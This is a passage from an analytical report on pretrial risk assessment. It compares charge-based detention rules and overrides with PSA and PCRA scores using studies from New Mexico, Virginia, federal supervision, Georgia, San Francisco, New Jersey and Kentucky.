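| Covered by House Bill 80 | 1,142 | 18.2% | 8.4% |
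| Top PSA category | 2,387 | 29.2% | 7.8% |
| Top PSA category and violence flag | 710 | 27.6% | 11.8% |

House Bill 80 required a charge for a first-degree felony or a listed serious violent offence, plus a past felony conviction or a past violation of release conditions. The row uses the narrower of two lists of offences. People are in the top PSA category if they score 6 on either scale or 5 on both. Under the county's matrix, judges are to consider detention for people in that category.

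People charged with violent felonies were less likely than other defendants to face any new charge. When they did face one, it was violent 47 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for the others. A violent felony charge therefore gives some indication of what kind of crime a person might commit next, but it is associated with a lower rather than higher chance that they will commit one at all.

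AUC allows a more exact comparison with the score. For a yes-or-no rule, it is the average of the share of people with the bad outcome whom the rule covers and the share of everyone else whom it leaves out. A rule for violent felony charges would have covered 400 of the 750 people with a new violent charge (53 percent) and left out 8,798 of the other 14,384 (61 percent), so its AUC for violence is 0.57. For new charges of any kind, the same calculation gives 0.45, which is worse than a coin toss. In the New Mexico felony cases that Severson and colleagues studied, the PSA's new-arrest score had an AUC of 0.678 and the violence flag had an AUC of 0.584.

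The score therefore predicts new crime in general much better than the charge does. For violence, the charge alone does about as well as the flag, mainly because the flag is a weak predictor. The small gap between 0.57 and 0.584 means little because the two samples differ.

This pattern also explains why cases with a violent charge can get more lenient recommendations under the PSA, which alarms its critics. *The Public Safety Assessment, Preventive Detention, and Rebuttable Presumptions in Bernalillo County* (Ferguson, De La Cerda and colleagues, 2021) covers all 23,345 felony cases that staff scored there over the same four years, including those of people who stayed in jail. The local matrix recommended release without supervision in 32.1 percent of cases with a violent charge and 15.3 percent of the rest. These recommendations fit the outcomes if the aim is to avoid new charges of any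 kind, but they are harder to defend if the aim is to avoid violence.

Moore and colleagues conclude that the broadest bills were little better than detaining released defendants at random. That fairly describes how little the bills would have achieved, though the difference between 6.7 and 3.8 percent is too large to be chance. Detaining everyone charged with a violent felony would have jailed 5,137 people who had no new charge in order to stop 400 who had a new violent one. That is about 13 needless detentions for each person with a new violent charge. For people who had the flag and were in the top PSA category, the figure is about 6.

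Whether 13 is too many depends on how much worse a violent crime is than a needless detention, as in the expected-harm argument for fixed rules. The same calculation for all released felony defendants gives between 16 and 17. A legislator who thinks a violent crime is 13 times as bad as a needless detention can support the violent felony rule, but one who thinks it is 17 times as bad should want to jail every felony defendant in the county. Only a narrow range of views between those two would therefore justify a rule that singles out violent charges.

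The score has a different weakness as a basis for detention. Of the 750 people who went on to face a violent charge, only 84 were among the 710 who had the flag and were in the top category. Moore and colleagues don't think the PSA should decide detention either, and they recommend showing judges the local rates for each score.

House Bill 80 did better than the charge alone because it also considered the person's record, as a score does. The man booked for robbery in San Francisco has no felony conviction and has never missed court, so the bill would probably not have covered him. House Bill 27, a broader proposal, required only a listed charge or a past violation of release conditions. The researchers estimate that it would have covered between 7,347 and 9,501 people, of whom at least 77 percent had no new charge. These estimates are shaky because the bill would have covered everyone with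 a past violation, and the same paper reports 10,516 such people.

Even a very broad rule would have had only a small effect on crime. People on release after a violent felony charge accounted for 228 of the 8,366 violent felony cases in the county, or about 3 percent. All released felony defendants together accounted for about 5 percent.

### What the New Mexico data leave out

Moore and colleagues could not observe the people judges had detained. This hardly matters for their own purpose, because the people a new presumption would add to those already detained are in the sample. It matters more for the general question of whether the charge predicts danger. Prosecutors and judges had already removed from the sample some of the people with the strongest evidence against them, which could make both the charge and the score look less useful than they are.

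The study's counts give some idea of how much data was missing. Defendants were released in 5,986 of the 8,366 violent felony cases, or about 72 percent, compared with about 70 percent of all felony cases. Judges don't seem to have held people charged with violence more often than others, though they may have chosen more carefully which of them to release. In first-degree felony cases, about half were released, and six of those 136 people faced a new violent charge. These numbers are too small to show whether a rule limited to murder would be accurate.

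Filed charges are also an imperfect measure of crime. They miss many offenses, because victims report only 52 percent of aggravated assaults and 47 percent of robberies to the police, according to survey estimates cited by Moore and colleagues. They may also overcount crime, since a study of the PSA in Los Angeles found that fewer than a third of pretrial rearrests led to a conviction. The New Mexico data use the original charge that prosecutors filed against the defendant, whereas San Francisco's exclusions depended on the charges police wrote at booking, which may be inflated and so could predict even less.

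### Virginia's presumptions against bail

New Mexico never adopted its presumptions, but Virginia had its own for 25 years. Defendants covered by the law had to show that they were not a danger and would come to court. The law began in 1996 with three conditions tied to major drug dealing. Virginia expanded it ten times, until it covered more than 40 circumstances, and repealed all of it in 2021.

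*Impacts of Presumptions Against Bail On Pretrial Release and Public Safety* (BenYishay, 2023) uses state records on 11,487 adults charged in October 2017 with an offence that could lead to jail. A presumption against bail definitely applied to 1,089 of them and may have applied to another 2,610. Half of the 1,089 were released before trial, compared with 85 percent of those who faced no presumption.

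Among people who were released, BenYishay found no difference in new arrests between those who had faced a presumption and those who had not. The margin of error included a rate up to about 4 percentage points higher for those who had faced a presumption. Fewer than 5 percent of either group faced a new violent charge.

The half who were never released are a bigger problem here than in New Mexico. If judges released only the safest people covered by a presumption, the released group would look harmless even if the rule was good at identifying danger. To address this, BenYishay adjusted first for age, sex and race, then added the details of the offence, the locality, a risk rating from Virginia's own tool and, finally, the time since release. If judges had been selecting the safer people, comparing people who were alike in these ways should have revealed a difference that the raw figures hid,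 but the estimated difference stayed at about zero throughout.

This is good evidence that judges weren't selecting people on the recorded traits. But judges also hear things that the records omit, such as a threat to a witness or a relative's offer to take the defendant in, and no adjustment could account for those. Suppose 5 percent of the released half faced a new violent charge, but 15 percent of the detained half would have if released. The rate for everyone under a presumption would then be 10 percent, twice the released group's rate. The Virginia data contain no evidence that the detained group's rate would be as high as 15 percent, but they don't rule it out.

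BenYishay also argues that the charge must be a weak predictor because all the recorded factors together explained at most 12 percent of the variation in new arrests. But a useful predictor can explain little of the variation. If half of all defendants had a 10 percent chance of arrest and the other half had a 30 percent chance, a variable that sorted them perfectly would explain only about 6 percent of the variation, because it would not identify which people in each group would be arrested. The 12 percent figure also includes the risk rating, so it is as much evidence against scores as against charges.

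The results from the two states are compatible. New Mexico's gap in new violent charges, about 3 percentage points, would fit within Virginia's margin of error. Virginia's rules also covered many circumstances unrelated to violence, such as drug distribution, so one would expect a weaker link with later violence.

Defendants with the lowest risk rating were much less likely to get out if a presumption applied, and the gap was at least as large for them as for those with the highest rating. After adjusting for other differences, BenYishay estimated that defendants subject to a presumption spent 58 more days in jail on average. If the presumptions caused that whole difference, they cost the state and its localities at least $65 million a year by the same estimate.

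### Adding violence to the matrix

A court that worries mainly about violence could keep the score but change the matrix that links it to release conditions. *Sensible pretrial reform* (Labrecque, Demichele and colleagues, 2024) compared the current design of the PSA's release conditions matrix with a version that also took account of the risk of future violence, using cases from 2017 to 2019 in three American counties. Both versions sorted people into three release levels.

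The violence-informed version better predicted arrests for new violent crimes, while the current version better predicted missed court dates. They predicted arrests of any kind about equally well. The people most likely to be violent are often not the people most likely to miss court, so a single ranking can't put both groups at the top. Similarly, New Mexico defendants charged with violent felonies had more violent charges but fewer charges overall.

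This partly supports the case for exclusions, because it confirms that the usual matrix gives too little weight to violence for a court that cares most about violence. But the remedy that Labrecque and colleagues tested still ranks people by estimated risk, whereas an exclusion treats every robbery defendant alike. A court could also avoid the trade-off by ranking people separately for each purpose, then sending reminders to those likely to miss court and paying closer attention to those likely to be violent.

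### What happens to accuracy when a rule overrides a score

The studies so far compare the charge and the score as alternative predictors. In San Francisco, however, the exclusion came after the score and replaced its result. The best data on this kind of override come from people serving federal sentences in the community, because officers there both score people and override the scores, and nearly everyone stays free long enough for researchers to observe outcomes.

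In *Risk Assessment Overrides* (2020), Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues followed 259,571 people on federal probation or on supervised release after prison. Officers had scored them on the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which uses 15 factors, including criminal record, work and drug use, to place people at one of four risk levels. Officers could then override the level, and did so for 10.6 percent of people, nearly always moving them to a higher one.

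About half of the overrides were policy overrides. Most of these were for people convicted of sex offences, and the rest were for persistent violence, severe mental illness or a long record at a young age. The other half were discretionary, and officers had to justify them in writing. The outcome was any new arrest within two years.

The sex-offence policy affected 12,321 people. The table shows how the score had sorted them and how they were sorted afterwards.

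| Level | People, by score | People, after override | New arrest, by score | New arrest, after override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5,596 | 0 | 6.5% | – |
| Low/moderate | 4,201 | 196 | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| Moderate | 2,523 | 623 | 25.0% | 10.8% |
| High | 1 | 11,502 | – | 13.8% |

The score had separated people with a 6.5 percent chance of a new arrest from people with a 25 percent chance. The override put nearly all of them into one "high" group, so an officer who saw only the final level could no longer tell them apart. That group's new-arrest rate was 13.8 percent, roughly the average of the groups it combined.

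Among these people, the AUC fell from 0.66 to 0.51. The table shows that the override increased ties from about 31 percent of the pairs that the AUC compares to about 89 percent. Nearly all the ties after the override were between two people rated "high". A tie counts as half a correct ranking, so the AUC had to end up close to 0.5.

Any rule that gives almost everyone in a group the same label will push the AUC within that group towards 0.5, even if the label is correct. If people convicted of sex offences had all been far more dangerous than everyone else, moving them to the top of the risk scale would have made the federal system's predictions more accurate overall, but the AUC within the group would still have fallen to 0.51. That figure measures how much information the rule discarded about differences within the group. Judging whether the group belonged at the top requires comparing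 its members with people outside it.

Within two years, 13.6 percent of the people the policy covered had a new arrest, compared with 18.9 percent of everyone in the study. By this measure, officers had moved a group with below-average risk to the highest level.

Discretionary overrides lowered the AUC much less, from 0.67 to 0.63. Officers usually moved people up by only one level, which preserved much of the original order. The contrast resembles the one between an exclusion and a bump-up. If officers had moved everyone up by exactly one level, and there had been room at the top, neither the order nor the AUC would have changed. For the small group of other policy overrides, the AUC fell from 0.63 to 0.60, a slight but statistically significant drop.

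The officers' written reasons suggest one source of the remaining loss. More than half concerned factors the PCRA had already counted, such as drug problems, criminal history and unemployment. Counting these factors twice raises the final level without adding new information about the person. San Francisco's exclusion for a violent charge combined with the violence flag did much the same thing.

Earlier studies, which Cohen and colleagues review, mostly point the same way:

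- Wormith and colleagues (2012) studied more than 26,000 Canadian adults and found that overrides, which officers used most often for people convicted of sex crimes, made a widely used score less accurate on every measure of reoffending.
- Guay and Parent (2018) found a fall in accuracy in another Canadian sample of 3,646 people, even though most of the 237 overrides there lowered the person's level.
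- McCafferty (2015) found only a small drop among 11,008 young people in Ohio, which was not statistically significant.

Excessive caution isn't the whole explanation, because officers who moved people to a lower risk level also made the ranking worse. Judges may have the same difficulty. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90 percent of the judges it studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it in bail decisions.

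### Whether closer supervision hid the danger

An officer could object that the people moved to "high" really were dangerous, and that they had few new arrests because the officer was watching them closely.

Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation because the overall rate of new arrests was 15.0 percent whether they grouped people by the original levels or by the adjusted ones. They describe the overrides as a "re-shuffling" of the same cases. But both calculations count the same people and the same arrests, so the two rates would match whether or not closer supervision prevented any arrests. Suppose 1,000 people would have had 250 new arrests under ordinary supervision, and closer supervision cut the number to 150. The overall rate would be 15 percent under both sets of levels. If closer supervision had no effect, the rate would be 25 percent under both.

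A better test compares people whom officers moved to a higher risk level with people at the same original level whose level they left unchanged. *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, 2016) made this comparison for 58,524 people, counting new arrests within one year.

| Level by score | New arrest, level unchanged | New arrest, moved to high | Monthly contacts, level unchanged | Monthly contacts, moved to high |
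|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.0% | 4.2% | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| Low/moderate | 10.9% | 10.8% | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| Moderate | 21.0% | 21.0% | 2.5 | 3.7 |

The objection has some basis, since people moved to "high" did get more supervision. Officers were in touch with low-scoring people who had an override, or with relatives, employers and others who knew them, almost three times as often as for low-scoring people without one. The probation office also paid for treatment for 55 percent of the low-scoring people with an override, compared with 10 percent of those without one.

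Yet their rate of new arrests almost exactly matched the rate for their original risk level. They may have been no riskier than the score indicated, with the extra supervision making little difference, or they may have been riskier, with supervision lowering their rate to what the score had predicted. The second explanation is less likely, because supervision would have had to offset the additional risk almost exactly at three different levels, but the data don't exclude it. Closer supervision can also increase arrests by bringing more offences to light, which complicates both explanations.

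Another difficulty is that the 2020 study counted an arrest for shoplifting the same as an arrest for a sex offence. An officer who puts someone convicted of a sex offence at the top level is presumably worried about another sex offence. If the policy identified people with a small chance of doing something terrible, a count of all arrests would hardly show it.

In the 2016 study, Cohen and colleagues also counted arrests for violence, including rape and sexual assault. The rate was 0.6 percent for low-scoring people, whether they were moved to "high" or left at "low", compared with 8.7 percent for people whose scores had placed them at the top. Schmidt and colleagues (2016) studied 388 young Canadians and found that overrides weakened predictions of violent and sexual reoffending as well as of other crime. So the loss of accuracy doesn't come only from counting petty arrests, though estimates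 for crimes this rare are very uncertain.

The federal sex-offence override was also meant to be temporary. Officers were supposed to place people at the top level while investigating them, then lower the level for those who turned out not to be dangerous. In that respect, the policy was closer to Multnomah County's holds until arraignment than to San Francisco's exclusions. Both studies recorded the level at the first assessment, so they evaluated the override as a prediction even though it was partly a precaution. The federal system later changed the policy, partly because research showed that the PCRA could predict general and violent reoffending for this group too. Officers now have to finish the investigation before they assign a level.

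These findings apply only partly to pretrial release. The people in the federal studies had been convicted, the follow-up lasted one or two years, and the override changed how closely officers supervised them. Merging groups has the same effect in both settings, though. San Francisco's robbery exclusion gave people with the lowest and highest scores the same recommendation, just as the sex-offence policy gave nearly everyone the same level. But when an exclusion leads to detention, the person cannot be arrested in the community, so nobody can make the comparison that was possible for people on supervision.

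### Georgia's harsher overrides

Research on parole in Georgia gives more support to overriding a score. The state's algorithm scores people from 1 to 10 and recommends standard supervision for scores up to 5, high supervision for 6 to 8, and specialised supervision for 9 and 10. Parole officers can choose a different level. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) examined 8,352 people who left prison between 2013 and 2015 with scores next to one of the two boundaries between levels.

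Of the people whose officers followed the algorithm, 62 percent had a new arrest within three years. The rate was 55 percent for those whose officers chose stricter supervision and 63 percent for those whose officers chose lighter supervision. After adjusting for various differences between the groups, the researchers estimated that a harsher override went with a reduction of 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points. Lighter overrides had no clear effect. (There were 941 harsher overrides and 1,254 lighter ones. One table in the paper has the two totals the wrong way round.)

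If harsher overrides caused that reduction, the officers' objection is a serious one. Among people whom officers moved up to specialised supervision after the algorithm had recommended high supervision, 56.3 percent had a new arrest, compared with 68.1 percent of those the algorithm itself had placed at the specialised level. As a prediction, the override looks like a mistake, because the people it moved to the top level were less likely to be arrested than the others there. But if the extra supervision prevented some of their arrests, the override served its purpose, and a test like the AUC can't distinguish that success from a bad prediction.

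It is less clear that the overrides caused the reduction. Assamidanov and Powell note that Georgia assigned parole officers at random, which would be a strong basis for comparing everyone who got a strict officer with everyone who got a lenient one. Their main analysis instead compares people who received an override with people who did not, and officers deliberately chose who received one.

People with harsher overrides were older than those whose officers followed the algorithm, and had fewer past felony arrests but more past arrests for violence. Twenty-three percent had been in prison for a property offence, compared with 35 percent of the other group. Similarly, in New Mexico, people charged with violent felonies had fewer new charges overall than other defendants. Officers may have given harsher overrides to people with violent histories who were already less likely to have a new arrest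 of any kind.

Assamidanov and Powell argue that any bias would understate the benefit, because officers would choose stricter supervision for people they thought more dangerous. Their own estimates don't support this very well. When they adjusted for criminal history, the apparent benefit fell from 8.0 points to 6.0. It should have grown if officers had been choosing people with worse prospects.

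Even if the benefit was real, it would offer little support for charge-based rules, because Georgia's officers made these decisions one person at a time and the benefit came from supervising people in the community. It would be a reason to let officials raise the level of supervision when they have grounds for concern, but not to raise it for everyone with the same charge, and even less to advise against releasing them.

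## Who controls the charge that triggers a rule, and who answers for it

A rule that overrides the score because of the charge gives power to whoever chooses the charge. Suppose a man grabs a phone from someone's hand on a San Francisco street and runs. The crime is robbery if he used force or fear and theft if he didn't, and witnesses may disagree about whether there was a struggle. Under the city's pilot rules, an officer who booked him for robbery instead of theft also determined the recommendation on his form, which would otherwise have depended on his scores.

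According to Lum and colleagues, almost nobody checked the officer's choice of booking charges. An officer who found one illegal gun could book the person for three guns or, in an extreme case, for murder. They base this example on one author's experience as a public defender. Prosecutors were supposed to discard inflated charges on review, but by then staff had already produced the recommendation.

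### Recommendations without the unproven charges

Lum and colleagues measured how much these charges affected recommendations. During the pilot, the San Francisco Public Defender's Office had scanned its clients' assessment forms. The researchers entered the data from 2,450 of them by hand, removed duplicates and incomplete forms, and linked the rest to court records, which left 1,916. For the roughly 88 percent of those cases that had finished, they worked out the recommendation twice, once from the booking charges and once from only the charges that ended in a conviction.

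| | Booking charges | Conviction charges only |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | 29.4% | 8.7% |
| Bump-up | 23.7% | 9.1% |
| Violence flag | 20.2% | 9.3% |
| Average recommendation (1 is lightest, 4 is strictest) | 3.0 | 2.5 |

About seven in ten exclusions disappeared. In 27.4 percent of cases, the person had received a stricter recommendation because of charges that were never proved.

The violence flag also became less than half as common, because a violent booking charge adds points towards it. Abolishing exclusions would therefore reduce the arresting officer's influence but not end it. The two six-point scores did not change, because neither uses the current charge.

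### Whether conviction is a fair yardstick

The 27.4 percent figure does not measure how often officers exaggerated. Police need only probable cause to make an arrest, while a conviction requires a guilty plea or proof beyond a reasonable doubt. A robbery charge can be reasonable when police make the arrest and fail later because the victim stops answering the prosecutor's calls.

Plea bargains covering several cases also inflate the figure. If a defendant pleaded guilty in one case and prosecutors dropped another in return, the study treated the dropped case as having no proven charges. When Lum and colleagues removed such cases, the numbers fell but the pattern stayed the same.

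Other problems lower the figure. Prosecutors often file the charges that police booked, and plea negotiations start from those charges, so an inflated charge can lead to an inflated conviction. Several studies that the researchers cite also found that detention leads people to plead guilty to charges they would otherwise have beaten. If a judge detains a man under a robbery exclusion and he pleads guilty to robbery to get out of jail, the study counts the charge as proven, and the conviction seems to justify the exclusion that helped produce it.

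The charges that prosecutors file about two days after booking might be a better yardstick, since they rest on much the same evidence the officer had. The researchers' court data included those charges, though their published comparison uses convictions. Comparing booking charges with filed charges would show how much a court could correct by recalculating the recommendation for everyone still in jail when prosecutors file. Recalculating would be easy because a computer can apply the rules instantly, but it would move control of the exclusion to the prosecutor, who is one side in the case. Unlike arresting officers, though, San Francisco's district attorney is elected by the city's voters.

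Lum and colleagues suggest putting a defence advocate at the jail to challenge weak charges early, but they concede that the police report usually isn't written by then. Their more practical suggestion is that a city track how often officers book people for a serious charge rather than a similar, lesser one, such as robbery rather than theft. A rise after the city adopted an exclusion, or a much higher rate among a few officers, would be a reason to investigate. The study did not test whether any officer was choosing charges to trigger the rule.

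### Why the racial gap disappeared

Unproven charges led to exclusions more often for Black defendants, yet affected final recommendations about equally.

| Made stricter by unproven charges | Black defendants | Other defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | 24.5% | 18.1% |
| Bump-up | 16.9% | 17.0% |
| Violence flag | 14.5% | 8.2% |
| Final recommendation | 27.2% | 27.5% |

Exclusions applied to 33.9 percent of Black defendants and 25.9 percent of everyone else. The gap arose mostly because police booked Black defendants on excluded charges more often. The share of exclusions that rested on unproven charges was similar for the two groups, at roughly 72 and 70 percent.

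The gap didn't lead to a gap in final recommendations because Black defendants also had higher scores. An exclusion doesn't change the recommendation for someone whose scores already lead to "Release Not Recommended". Suppose police book 25 of 100 people in one group on excluded charges that later fail, and 10 of those 25 have scores that already lead to that recommendation. In another group of 100, police book 18 people on such charges, and 3 of them have such scores. The failed charges change the recommendation for 15 people in each group.

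This sort of equality can disappear when the grid changes. If a city redesigned its grid so that scores alone never led to a recommendation against release, but kept its exclusions, the failed charges would change the recommendation for 25 people in the first group and 18 in the second. Lum and colleagues warn that making a grid more lenient could expose a racial gap in this way. The PSA's sponsors now advise courts to take detention out of the grid. A court that did so but ignored their advice on exclusions would run this risk.

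Judges in San Francisco also saw exclusions and violence flags marked separately from the final recommendation on the form. A judge who reacted to those marks might have treated Black defendants more harshly even when the recommendations were equal. The study had no data on judges' decisions.

### The killing at Twin Peaks

On July 4, 2017, San Francisco police arrested Lamonte Mims for possessing a gun. He was 19 and on probation for breaking into cars. A week later, according to WGBH's *Did a Bail Reform Algorithm Contribute to This San Francisco Man's Murder* (2017), Judge Sharon Reardon released him under assertive case management, the strictest form of release in the city's framework. Five days later, Mims and Fantasy Decuir robbed Edward French, a 71-year-old photographer, at the Twin Peaks viewpoint, and Decuir shot him dead. Both are serving life without parole for the murder, according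 to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Fantasy Decuir and Lamonte Mims Sentenced to Life*.

The recommendation the judge followed was wrong. ABC7 News reported that staff had answered "no" when asked whether Mims had ever been sentenced to incarceration, although he had served three months. The correct answer would have added two points. KTVU's *Twin Peaks killing raises questions on computer program that evaluates inmates* gives his score as six. If six was his point total for new arrest, the two missing points would have raised his score on that scale from 4 to 5. The agency that ran the assessments told the judges that it would not have recommended release if staff had answered correctly.

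Supporters of fixed rules can point out that an exclusion for gun possession would have applied to Mims despite the mistake. The city had no such exclusion at the time, but later added firearm charges to its list. Even a bump-up would have changed his recommendation to "Release Not Recommended", but it was unclear whether the city's rule on using a weapon covered carrying a gun. An accurate score would have led to the same recommendation without any rule about guns, so the case supports checking the paperwork at least as much as it supports fixed rules.

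It was also hard to say who was responsible. French's partner wanted the judge held to account, and his sister blamed the prosecutor for not opposing release. According to the transcript KTVU obtained, the prosecutor had told the court that the assessment "appears to take into consideration all of the materials in my file" and asked only that Mims report four times a week if released. The head of the assessment agency admitted the error but noted that the court also receives the defendant's criminal record, where someone could presumably have spotted the jail sentence.

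Faddoul and colleagues cite the case as one in which the judge remained legally accountable while the public blamed the tool. That is only partly right, given what French's partner said, but much of the coverage did attribute the recommendation to a computer. NPR's report on WGBH's website described the judge as following a computer-generated score, although the advice came from a grid that local officials had designed. Eric Siddall, a Los Angeles prosecutor, told NPR that judges find such a tool hard to resist "because it's couched in science".

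An exclusion can seem as authoritative as a statistical score, with less justification. Lum and colleagues worry that a judge who sees "Release Not Recommended" on a statistical form will assume that being booked for robbery has been shown to make a person riskier, when officials chose to put robbery on a list. Anyone can read and contest such a list if they know it exists, so the form itself needs to show the judge and the defence lawyer that the advice came from a policy.

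### How New Jersey changed its gun rules

New Jersey's bail reform took effect in January 2017. That April, police arrested a convicted felon for having a gun, and a court released him the next day. Three days later he allegedly killed 26-year-old Christian Rodgers. Rodgers's mother claimed that the man had been released because of a low PSA score.

The same month, the New Jersey Attorney General's Office asked the court administration to change both the PSA and the state's decision-making framework. It wanted to "make it more likely judges would impose detention" for gun crimes, for dangerous attempts to elude police, and for new crimes by people on pretrial release, probation or parole. The request could be sensible, but it concerned what judges should do and did not claim that the tool was predicting badly.

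Glenn Grant, the acting head of the courts' administration, told legislators that staff were still assessing data for and against the requests but change was likely (Beach Radio, *Make a mistake with this, somebody dies*). He may have already seen preliminary results. On May 24, the attorney general used his own authority to order prosecutors to seek detention for serious gun crimes (Associated Press, 2017).

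The state Supreme Court approved new rules for the framework the next day. New Jersey Courts' *Supreme Court Approves Changes to Pretrial Release Recommendations for Gun Crimes* lists what changed:

- Thirteen weapons offences now led to a recommendation against release. Eight were gun crimes, such as possessing an assault firearm, and five involved other weapons, such as explosives.
- Eight more weapons charges led to closer monitoring.
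- People with charges pending from two earlier releases also got a recommendation against release.

Prosecutors asked for stricter rules, court administrators proposed a version of them, and the justices approved it, within about two months and without a vote by legislators. The public defender's office took part in the discussions, and the foundation behind the PSA supplied an analysis. Grant said the decision was based on "empirical data" and on concerns from people in the justice system, but the announcement included no figures that would let an outsider judge how much each counted.

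Legislators took over with the 2022 gun law. To apply it, the courts added a rule for combinations of charges, set out in Grant's directive. For instance, a charge of burglary or aggravated assault now leads to a recommendation against release if the person also faces a firearm charge. The charging decision therefore matters more, because adding a gun charge to a burglary case can by itself change the recommendation.

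A court rule once let judges treat any recommendation against release as enough evidence to overcome the presumption of release. The state Supreme Court revised the rule because it suggested that judges could detain someone "based solely on a recommendation against release", as Upturn noted in its comments to California's courts. The 2022 law also restored judges' power to treat such a recommendation as enough evidence, but only for certain gun crimes.

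Legislators require staff to write the same recommendation for everyone facing the charge, then allow judges to use it as evidence against each defendant. This is somewhat circular, because the judge learns nothing from the recommendation about the defendant beyond the charge. The defendant can still rebut it, and voters know which legislators to blame, which was harder to know when agencies negotiated the rule.

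Rodgers's mother sued the foundation, arguing among other things that the PSA was defective because it left out gun possession, but no court ruled on whether the tool had failed her son. In *Rodgers v. Laura and John Arnold Foundation*, the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey dismissed the case in 2019 because the PSA is information rather than a product. The court added that a judge's freedom to reject the recommendation makes it hard to argue that the tool caused a release. In *June Rodgers v. Christopher Christie* (Krause, 2020), the appeals court agreed that the PSA isn't a product and did not reach causation. When a release goes wrong, the judge and the tool's maker can each shift responsibility to the other.

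### Cover for judges

Some judges openly use scores as protection from criticism. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts. One, whom he calls Judge Hall, admitted citing the score "as a justification to do something that a victim doesn't want us to do". Others feared ending up in the newspaper if they released someone who then hurt somebody, but they faced no similar scrutiny for detaining a person who would have been harmless.

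The same judges disregarded the score when it was inconvenient. In one hearing that Esthappan watched, a defendant with a low score was accused of a battery involving a gun with an extended magazine. The judge interrupted his lawyer to order detention, explaining that the charge outweighed the score. She did not need an exclusion rule to order detention, which supports the view that judges can apply such rules themselves. But she had to give her reason in open court, where the lawyer could hear it.

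Kentucky provides firmer evidence that a recommendation gives judges some protection from blame. In 2011, the state began recommending release without money bail for people rated low or moderate risk, while making no recommendation for those rated high. McKay (2025), in *Who decides*, explains how this allowed a comparison between people with 13 points, the top of the moderate range, and people with 14. Judges already saw the risk categories, so only the recommendation was new. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that lenient decisions rose by 40 percent in marginal cases and did not change for people just above the cutoff. Her explanation is that a judge who follows the recommendation can share the blame if the release goes badly.

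If she is right, an exclusion probably has the opposite effect. A judge who releases someone against printed advice takes on more of the blame than a judge who had no advice. The rule has this effect even if it persuades no one that robbery defendants are dangerous.

### Overrides before the hearing

Judges can depart from the tool's recommendation, and in some places the pretrial officers who prepare the report can also override it before the hearing. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work, 48 of them in Virginia. The recommendation there depends on a risk level and the type of charge. Officers can override it if they write a short justification, but the state tells them not to do so in more than 15 percent of cases.

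Some officers had in effect created their own exclusions. One never recommended bond for people charged with child sex offences, "based just on the optics of the charge". Another did the same in rape cases, so that the judge would have to take responsibility for any release: "I am overriding a computer, let the judge override me".

The 15 percent limit does little to prevent this. If 40 of an office's 1,000 cases involve rape or child sex offences, its officers can recommend against release in all 40 and still override only 4 percent of cases. An unwritten exclusion like this is worse than San Francisco's in one respect, because a defence lawyer can't look it up. Abolishing the official list might therefore replace some written exclusions with unwritten ones.

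Officers could also influence the result without a formal override. They could describe aggravating circumstances in the report, and doing so didn't count towards the limit. One admitted to changing the answers on employment and drug use in borderline cases to see whether the recommendation changed, and sometimes keeping the new answers. Two officers in the same agency disagreed about whether a person needed to work 20 or 30 hours a week to count as employed. Officers have less influence over an exclusion, because the charge that triggers it is already on the booking sheet.

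Interviews can't show how common any of these practices are, and one officer believed that nobody should override the tool at all. But Riley makes a good case that studying only judges' decisions will miss some of the discretion in the system, because a judge may be agreeing with an officer who had already disagreed with the tool.

### Requiring written reasons

One way to hold officials accountable for these choices is to require written explanations. Under the New Jersey Legislature's *2021 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2021), judges who depart from the risk assessment's recommendation when setting the terms of release must explain why in the document that authorises the release. The provision that California dropped from Senate Bill 10 also put the judge's reasons in the "order for release", as Faddoul and colleagues quote it.

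When combined with an exclusion, such a rule means a judge must explain a decision to release someone. Kentucky instead requires judges to explain a decision to deny release in some drug cases. The Kentucky General Assembly's *218A.135* (2011) covers certain drug charges that normally lead to probation. A judge must release the person without requiring money up front unless they are a flight risk or a danger, and must give the reasons for any refusal in a written order, whatever a tool recommends.

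Stated reasons can still explain little. Judges in Esthappan's study often announced a decision "despite" the score and followed it with a few stock phrases. Federal probation officers' reasons for their overrides often only repeated what the score had already counted. But researchers could discover that only because the officers had written their reasons down, and an appeal court can also review a poor explanation more easily than none.

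The wording of the requirement also matters. In 2015, the Kentucky General Assembly considered a bill that would have required clear and convincing evidence to refuse release, with written reasons "specific to the defendant". A judge could not have met that requirement by naming only the charge, because the same reason would apply to everyone booked for it.

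## What judges do with scores, presumptions and discretion

Giving judges the score and letting them weigh the charge works better than a fixed rule only if they use that discretion well. The score can't improve their decisions if they ignore it, and if they detain nearly everyone charged with robbery, the court in effect has an unwritten robbery exclusion.

### How often judges follow the advice

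The San Francisco public defender estimated that judges followed more than 90 percent of recommendations against release. That is one person's account, and studies of other places have found much lower adherence.

*Examining Adherence to the Public Safety Assessment and Release Conditions Matrix* (Bechtel, Grodensky and colleagues, 2024) covers 8,486 cases from 2017 and 2018 in a large southeastern county. Judges followed pretrial officers' recommendations in 53 percent of the cases. The officers could recommend detention, even though the county's matrix never did.

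| Officer's advice | Cases | Judge released | Judge detained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 1,867 | 81% | 19% |
| Detain | 6,619 | 55% | 45% |

Most of the disagreement came from judges releasing people whom officers had recommended detaining. Officers recommended detention for more than half of the people with the lowest risk score for missing court, while judges released 86 percent of the people with that score.

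Judges may have used the PSA scores despite the low adherence. They detained 14 percent of people with the lowest new-arrest score and 71 percent of people with the highest. That gap was wider than the one in the officers' advice, which favored detention for 53 percent and 92 percent of the same two groups. But the judges may instead have reached similar conclusions from the same criminal records.

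Among released people whose cases had ended, police made a new arrest in 17 percent of cases where the judge had rejected advice to detain, compared with 7 percent where the officer had advised release. But the difference was no longer statistically significant once Bechtel and colleagues accounted for the scores and a few personal characteristics. The officers' advice therefore seems to have added little to the score. (About half of the county's cases were still open, so these figures leave out many of the longer ones.)

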